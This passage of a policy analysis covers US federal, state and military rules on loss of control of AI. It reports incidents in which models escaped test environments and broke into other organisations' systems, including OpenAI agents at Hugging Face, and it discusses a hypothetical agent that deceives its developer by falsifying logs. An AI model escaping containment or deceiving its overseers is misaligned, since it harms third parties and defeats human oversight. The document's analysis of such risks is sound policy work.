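Biden's order created a category of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The definition, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) published with annotations, gives three examples of the danger. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or find and exploit software flaws automatically. The third example is a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

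That comes close to the "active" loss of control that the *International AI Safety Report* later described, in which a system works against its overseers. But the word "permitting" could also cover a person using a model to hide from the authorities. The definition also included models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous because, as Paul Scharre of CNAS explained, anyone with the model and a few hundred dollars can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous tasks.

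Developers of these models had to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results, including the results of any tests of whether a model could copy itself. Until the Commerce Department set another threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in China's draft export controls. A developer had to report alarming results but could still release the model.

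Very little of the White House's long *Executive Order 14110* concerned loss of control. It also dealt at length with discrimination, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, in an order whose title described the cancelled measures as "harmful". In June 2025 the Commerce Department changed the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

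### The AI Action Plan

The administration's main strategy document, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the extract reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

America's AI Action Plan discusses control as a research problem. It proposes a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. According to the plan, engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so the armed forces cannot safely rely on it where lives are at stake. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the programme and wanted it to also cover interactions between several agents. According to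 the law firm McDermott's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, the plan also proposes a consortium, led by the Commerce Department and its standards agency NIST, to develop better ways of measuring AI systems.

Revoking Biden's order made less difference to research than to developers' duties, because a researcher paid to make models controllable would do much the same work whether the sponsor feared a catastrophe or an unreliable weapon. Developers no longer had to report dangerous test results to the federal government, and under the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), whether to release a model, and in what form, was "fundamentally up to the developer".

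### Government access before release

This position lasted less than a year. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws, and withheld it from the public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" afterwards among officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models.

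On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, it works roughly as follows:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer with a model that may qualify offers it to the government.
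3. The government has a window of 30 days to examine the model before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides when a model crosses the threshold, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Under the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities". It does not measure whether a model deceives its overseers or resists shutdown.

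A cyber test is still somewhat relevant to loss of control, because a model that hacks well has one of the abilities it would need to escape. But the test measures only what the model can do, so a model that hacks only when its operator asks would get the same score as an equally skilled one that also breaks into computers on its own initiative. A deceptive model with mediocre hacking skills might not reach the threshold.

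In its briefing, the Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a move from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. This is broadly right, although the benchmark measures the damage a model could do to other people's systems. The service also notes that the review could miss things because developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short.

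The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. The framework does not cover open-weight models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who specialises in AI, thought the framework was never suited to advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. It depends on voluntary cooperation, which Chinese laboratories have little reason to offer.

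### Two models withdrawn, and the argument about licensing

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could also act without a company's consent. Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using it. Anthropic then withdrew its two most advanced models for all users and restored them on 1 July.

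Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive technology abroad. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, gives two grounds for applying them to Fable 5: concern about technologies essential to national security, and a disagreement over a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The fear was therefore that an adversary would misuse the model, and nobody had accused it of acting on its own.

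Then, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's objection that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default".

Critics conclude that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, made this case in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but within a month of signing it the government had forced one leading developer to withdraw its best models and persuaded another to limit a release, and any company that considers declining the "voluntary" review knows about both cases. *The Trump Administration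 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, also calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, objects more to how the government used its power than to the power itself. Officials followed no formal testing process, had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous, and intervened after customers had begun using the model. Because the government was already quarrelling with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether it was acting on a safety concern or punishing a company it disliked.

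The administration describes its policy differently. The order's opening section attributes American leadership in AI to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the country ahead. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines, but the final text rules this out. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. On the administration's account, the June directive, which lasted 19 days, was an ordinary use of existing export law against a particular security problem.

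The critics describe more accurately what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI, which in practice could not release their models as they wished. It is less certain that every developer of a covered model needs permission, because outsiders cannot read the framework or see what happens to a company that refuses. A published licensing law would at least state the test a model must pass and let a rejected company appeal.

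### The Pentagon and Anthropic

On 5 June, a week before the export directive, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires the AI systems that the military and intelligence agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". "Controllable" is as vague as 可控 is in Chinese policy, because it leaves open who controls the systems. The Pentagon and Anthropic were already in a dispute over that question.

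Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

The Pentagon argues that Anthropic could weaken a tool that soldiers rely on, because the company can retrain its models, change their safeguards or refuse certain uses. An air force would not want to buy a missile that its maker could disable in flight because the maker disapproved of the target. Another argument for the government's position is that voters can remove the officials who decide how the armed forces use AI, but not the executives of an AI company.

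Anthropic's side of the argument is that a company may decide what it sells and on what terms, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else. Declaring the company a security risk goes much further than switching suppliers, because it may deter other customers and warns other developers not to ask for similar limits. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, which matters a great deal if the customer wants the model to choose targets.

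Each side has so far won one court ruling. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The designations rest on different laws, so the rulings do not strictly contradict each other. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

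The appeals court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the European rules. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer's ability to modify its model counts towards keeping the model under control, whereas the Pentagon sees that ability as a threat. Chinese officials would probably recognise the Pentagon's worry, since it resembles the one behind 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") technology, except that the Pentagon distrusts a supplier from its own country. A treaty requiring AI to remain under human control would not settle the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because humans are in control on either view.

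### Loss of control returns, voluntarily

In mid-September 2026 the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). Two weeks later he and six of the companies signed an agreement that came closer to naming loss of control than any federal policy since Biden's order.

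The White House Accord on Super Intelligence uses the administration's new name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, during training as well as after release, and ensures that they do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways".
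- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The clause on unintended access followed a series of incidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also reported models that went beyond their own test environments. The accord responds to things models had already done, whereas Biden's order described a danger that a model might pose in future. The accord also covers training, a stage at which it is less certain that the EU's rules apply.

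The accord is nevertheless much weaker than the EU's code. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, and he said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them on the day of the signing. The accord does say that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

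A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is meant to take the work further. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. The task force is also building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders told the companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but no new rules were discussed at the meeting.

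In December the task force agreed the accord's first deadlines with the companies. By the end of 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting. No date has been set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each company writes its own standards, so it could meet every deadline with low ones.

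The government has its own testers at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI. NIST had earlier agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive their major new models before and after release, but the agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results. The centre's independence is in some doubt. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the White House wants to win the AI race, the centre's staff may be reluctant to tell it that a leading American model is unsafe.

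### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals to replace these voluntary arrangements with law. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

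| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What applies before release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model | The developer needs government approval | The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |

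The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It grew out of a June draft by Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised its attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding state laws, ArcaMax reported. Bullock called it the best federal proposal so far but judged that it would do more harm than good as written.

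The FRONTIER Act followed in July. It provides for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's revision in November made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. It also added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). Chinese officials had warned of the same process two months earlier in the preface to their AI Safety Governance Framework. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

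Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn the informal system into an open licensing regime. This would answer much of the criticism of the June withdrawals, because companies would know that they needed approval before launching a model. Whether licensing protected against loss of control would depend on what the evaluators tested. If the regulator adopted the current cyber benchmark, it could license a model that deceived its developers.

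The SAFE AI Act deals with loss of control most directly. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it released them. The tests would therefore cover models that a laboratory does not release, which China's 2023 rules exempt and the EU AI Act may not cover. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so an outside company hacked by a model that had escaped from a test could claim compensation even though nobody had ordered the attack.

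The draft would also let CAISI require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". According to Hashim and colleagues, it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The oversight in the SAFE AI Act is of researchers' work on the next model, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers uses of AI such as ranking job applicants, which a recruiter would oversee. An applicant may miss out on a job because of a recruiter's mistake. If researchers stopped understanding how each model built its successor, they might not notice a dangerous flaw until many later models had inherited it.

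Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise". Some Republicans want at least an emergency power. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for technology, supports a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

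The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would not have to follow limits on the pace of development until mid-2028. On the shortest estimates Hashim and colleagues report, AI could be training more powerful successors by itself a year earlier.

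## Loss of control in the laws of California, New York and Illinois

While Congress debates its bills, the most explicit American laws on loss of control come from three states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 covers companies that train "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million. The law uses the phrase "loss of control" but does not define it, so readers have to infer its meaning from the definitions around it.

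### What California treats as catastrophic

The central term is "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve the model doing one of three things:

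- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The laws come closest to defining loss of control when they refer to a model evading control. This is control by the company that built the model and whoever is using it, not by the state or humanity as a whole. A model can carry out an unsupervised cyberattack without evading control, for example if its developer could have stopped it at any moment but failed to watch it.

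California's definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. California therefore has little authority over how the Pentagon uses a model. The EU AI Act similarly excludes military systems. California's definition also doesn't count a fall in share prices as property damage.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify models capable of causing a catastrophe and what they do about them. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". As under the EU's code of practice, the company chooses its own thresholds. California can fine a company for breaking its framework. The company may loosen the framework, but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

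### When a company has to report

A company must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES):

- Someone accesses, alters or removes a model's weights without authorisation, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
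- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

If an agent escaped its developer's control and stole $900 million from bank accounts without hurting anyone, the theft by itself would not trigger a report, because the loss is below $1 billion. If the agent also disrupted a hospital and injured one patient, the developer would have to report a loss of control, because that clause requires only one injury. The clause on catastrophic risk appears to require more than 50 injuries or $1 billion in losses.

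Only the deception clause can require a report before anyone has been harmed. If the agent had falsified its logs to hide the theft from its developer, the company might have to report it however much was stolen. The clause covers only deception of the developer, so deceiving a customer would not be enough. The company also has to judge whether the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law does not specify how to measure that.

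The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. If a model deceived its monitors during a test of its hacking skills, the clause could still apply, because that test was not designed to elicit deception.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. She had negotiated an amendment that replaced most of the original text with California's. The New York State Senate's text of the amended bill (2026) has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same four critical safety incidents as California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 also lists these incidents. Illinois's governor signed that bill on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity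 regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

The main differences are in deadlines, fines and audits.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it occurred |
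| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | Separate rule for imminent risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Internal use of models | Risk summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Risk summaries every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Regular risk summaries |
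| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

For Illinois, the reporting deadline comes from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to submit summaries from Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and the penalties from Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026). New York's penalties come from BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The original New York bill allowed much higher penalties of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

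These fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. In California, a developer just large enough to be fined would pay at most 0.2 percent of its annual revenue per violation. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

More significantly, all three states will receive summaries of what might go wrong when a company uses its own models internally, including models it has never released. New York also gives its regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, slightly more influence than California gives Cal OES. The office must agree to any unusual schedule for the summaries, and companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk.

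Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. According to Skadden, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any deviations and recommend improvements. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the company must publish a summary within 30 days. Auditors could catch a company that ignored its own framework, but it is less clear that they could object to a framework whose thresholds were too high.

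Lawyers disagree about when Illinois will start requiring companies to have a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework and audit requirements both begin in January 2028, while MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says only the audit requirement is delayed until then. The date matters little for companies that must publish a framework in California anyway.

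The laws may also apply to foreign developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and that California's has no express territorial limit. New York's law could therefore, in principle, cover a large Chinese developer whose model ran in the state, but collecting a fine would be difficult if the company had no American assets.

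### What companies have filed in California

The public does not know whether any company has reported a critical safety incident. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. SB 53 exempts these reports and the summaries on internal use from the state's public records law. Cal OES must produce anonymised, aggregated reports on incidents every year from 1 January 2027.

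The best public evidence on whether California has received any reports through its portal comes from a state legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow of Cal OES whether any had come in. Snow replied that the state was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He did not say that any reports had been received. He had told the committee earlier that what officials knew about that summer's incidents came from voluntary disclosure.

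Snow did not explain which condition the incident had failed to meet. Bauer-Kahan listed the possible thresholds as computing power, spending, 50 deaths or injuries, and $1 billion in damage. In that exchange, neither mentioned the deception clause, although it requires no injury or damage.

SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites. In a transparency report, a company must summarise a new model's catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. These documents are weak evidence that SB 53 has changed anything, because the legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and the "system card" a company issues for a new model can serve as its transparency report. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

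Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, had predicted this difficulty in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that enforcement would depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". SB 53 does protect employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger, and this protection extends to a developer's smaller models. That extension could be useful, since Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that one of the models in her company's own incidents was not a frontier model. She also asked whether the computing threshold should be lower.

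### Whether the threshold is too high

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This argument has some merit, because an emergency office that received a report about every misbehaving agent might miss a serious one.

California's legislature wrote that it wanted timely reports so that officials could respond when dangerous capabilities emerged. A law that requires a report only when there is a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage will mostly produce evidence after the harm has happened. California's law failed to serve the legislature's purpose when AI systems broke into other companies' computers and no report was due, even if Cal OES interpreted the law correctly.

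Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill. A duty to report would not have stopped the attack, but audits might have exposed the weak test environment beforehand.

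OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). The following month, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which came out on 18 November. The state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and keep verified procedures for shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement.

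These powers are so far only recommendations, but they would be far stronger than those in SB 53 and would deal with loss of control before it injured anyone.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

A valid federal law would override any conflicting provisions in these state laws, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's main spending bill, as Government Technology reported, but dropped it before passing the bill. Trump then issued an executive order to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court to strike the laws down or Congress to override them.

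In June 2026, two members of Congress tried again to override state AI laws, in the draft that became the FRONTIER Act, but the current bills leave stronger state laws in place.

Supporters of a single federal law object to each state setting its own rules. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that federal regulation would be better. The objection is weaker against these three laws than against state AI laws in general, because the three laws' definitions are nearly identical. A company that designed its reporting to meet the 72-hour deadline would usually meet California's deadline too. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine even calls the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard".

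The states have also made it easy for federal law to replace their own rules. If the federal government adopts reporting rules at least as strict as California's, Cal OES may let companies follow those instead. Illinois goes further, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, because its emergency agency must recognise equivalent federal rules on audits and catastrophic risk as well as reporting.

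### What an international agreement could borrow

US states could not negotiate an agreement with China or the EU on their own. The Constitution bars them from making treaties and requires the consent of Congress for other compacts with foreign powers. California's law allows officials to pass incident reports to the federal government but does not mention foreign governments. A Chinese official who wanted to learn about an escaped American model would need the federal government's cooperation.

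State law could still supply some of the text. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for policies "beyond our borders" when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government opposes state laws.

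*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, makes the fullest case for California as a testing ground. It argues that governments may entrench bad rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to help with this dilemma by producing evidence about AI's risks. The report says that many governments will want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders, so California's experience of deciding what to report and how to sort the reports could be useful elsewhere. It also says that California still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

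That last point limits the case considerably, because the system has not yet produced any public evidence from an incident report. Negotiators could still copy the format of its reports. A report to California or New York gives the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Two governments could exchange this information without revealing a model's weights or how to repeat an attack.

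The deception clause would also be worth borrowing, because it covers how a model acts toward the people in charge of it and does not depend on the number of casualties. Negotiators would need to drop or define "materially increased catastrophic risk", since otherwise each government could decide that its own companies' incidents never qualified. The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion would be a poor basis for early warning between governments, because they would probably learn of a disaster that large from the news anyway.

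## Human control of weapons and nuclear launch

Civilian AI rules mostly do not apply to the armed forces. Governments instead address human control over force in defence policies, papers for UN talks and leaders' statements, hardly any of which are legally binding. Human control over force means that a person must make, or be able to reverse, a decision to use weapons. The United States, China and European governments all accept this principle, but each words it differently.

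### The American directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon adopted this wording in 2012 and kept it in 2023. CNAS (2023) called the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the UN, so changing it would have been very significant.

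American officials chose the word "judgment" over "control". A commander can exercise judgment before a weapon acts, by deciding where to send it, against what and for how long. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, American diplomats argued that an operator who reflexively approves every strike a machine recommends controls the weapon but exercises little judgment. The evidence on automation bias supports their argument. However, their wording lets the Pentagon count as judgment a decision that a commander made hours before the machine picked its target.

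The directive does not define "appropriate levels", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive mainly sets up a procedure. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if the operator can override it. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces use them. At the second review, they check that:

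- training and controls let people exercise appropriate judgment;
- tests have covered realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do;
- engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves;
- operators can easily understand the controls and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off;
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

The review is not required for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles, where a person might react too slowly. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

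Several of these checks resemble the requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, so the Pentagon already requires for its weapons much of what the EU will require for high-risk AI systems such as hiring software.

The directive also has gaps. It excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not itself a weapon, which may leave out software that only recommends targets to a person. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software-driven "kill chain", which runs from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive binds only the Pentagon. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

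The United States is revising its formula. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to CSIS. One aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026), a Democrat, asked the defense secretary how he would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a modest update to the definitions because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

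If the Pentagon met its deadline, a newer text has been in force since early September. That text could keep the phrase about human judgment and still weaken human control, for example by exempting more weapons from review. The phrase is too vague to rule out any weapon by itself, so the tests and reviews matter more.

### China's five conditions

China's working paper for UN talks in Geneva in July 2022 divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which countries should ban, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control. People must be able to suspend them at any time, and the weapons must comply with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

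An unacceptable weapon has five basic characteristics:

- It carries enough explosive, or has other sufficient means, to kill.
- No person intervenes in or controls it at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings, so that its abilities grow beyond what people expected.

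China had listed the same five in 2018. The last comes closer than anything else in the three formulas to the worry about loss of control in China's AI Safety Governance Framework.

Chinese diplomats have argued that countries need to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons before they can regulate them, and should negotiate a binding treaty when conditions are ripe. Agreeing on a definition first makes some sense, because a badly drafted ban might cover missile defences that armies have used for decades. But it also lets any government postpone a treaty by disputing the definition.

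### European positions

In 2018 the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for a ban on weapons that lack "meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking targets. The resolution does not bind member states, which decide for themselves how to arm their forces. In joint statements in Geneva, the EU has similarly said that people must make the decisions about lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable for them.

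EU member states disagree about how far a ban on autonomous weapons should go. France and Germany have supported banning those that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the others, for example by limiting their targets and where and how long they operate. Austria, Belgium and Ireland have helped lead the campaign for a binding treaty.

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. "Meaningful" was meant to exclude operators who press a button without understanding what will happen, so the American objection to "control" applies less to the European phrase. But governments have not agreed on what makes control meaningful, and the Pentagon has not defined "appropriate" either.

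### One drone under all three formulas

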